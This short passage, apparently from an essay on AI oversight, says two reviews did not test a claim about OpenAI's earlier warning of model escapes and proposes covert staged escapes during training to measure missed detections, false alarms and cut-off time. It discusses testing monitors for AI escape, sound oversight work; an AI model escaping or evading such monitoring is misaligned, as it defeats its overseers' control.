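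Neither review tested the claim about the earlier warning. In a convincing test, outsiders would stage escapes during ordinary training runs without OpenAI's staff knowing, then publish the missed escapes, the false alarms and the time it took someone to cut the connection.
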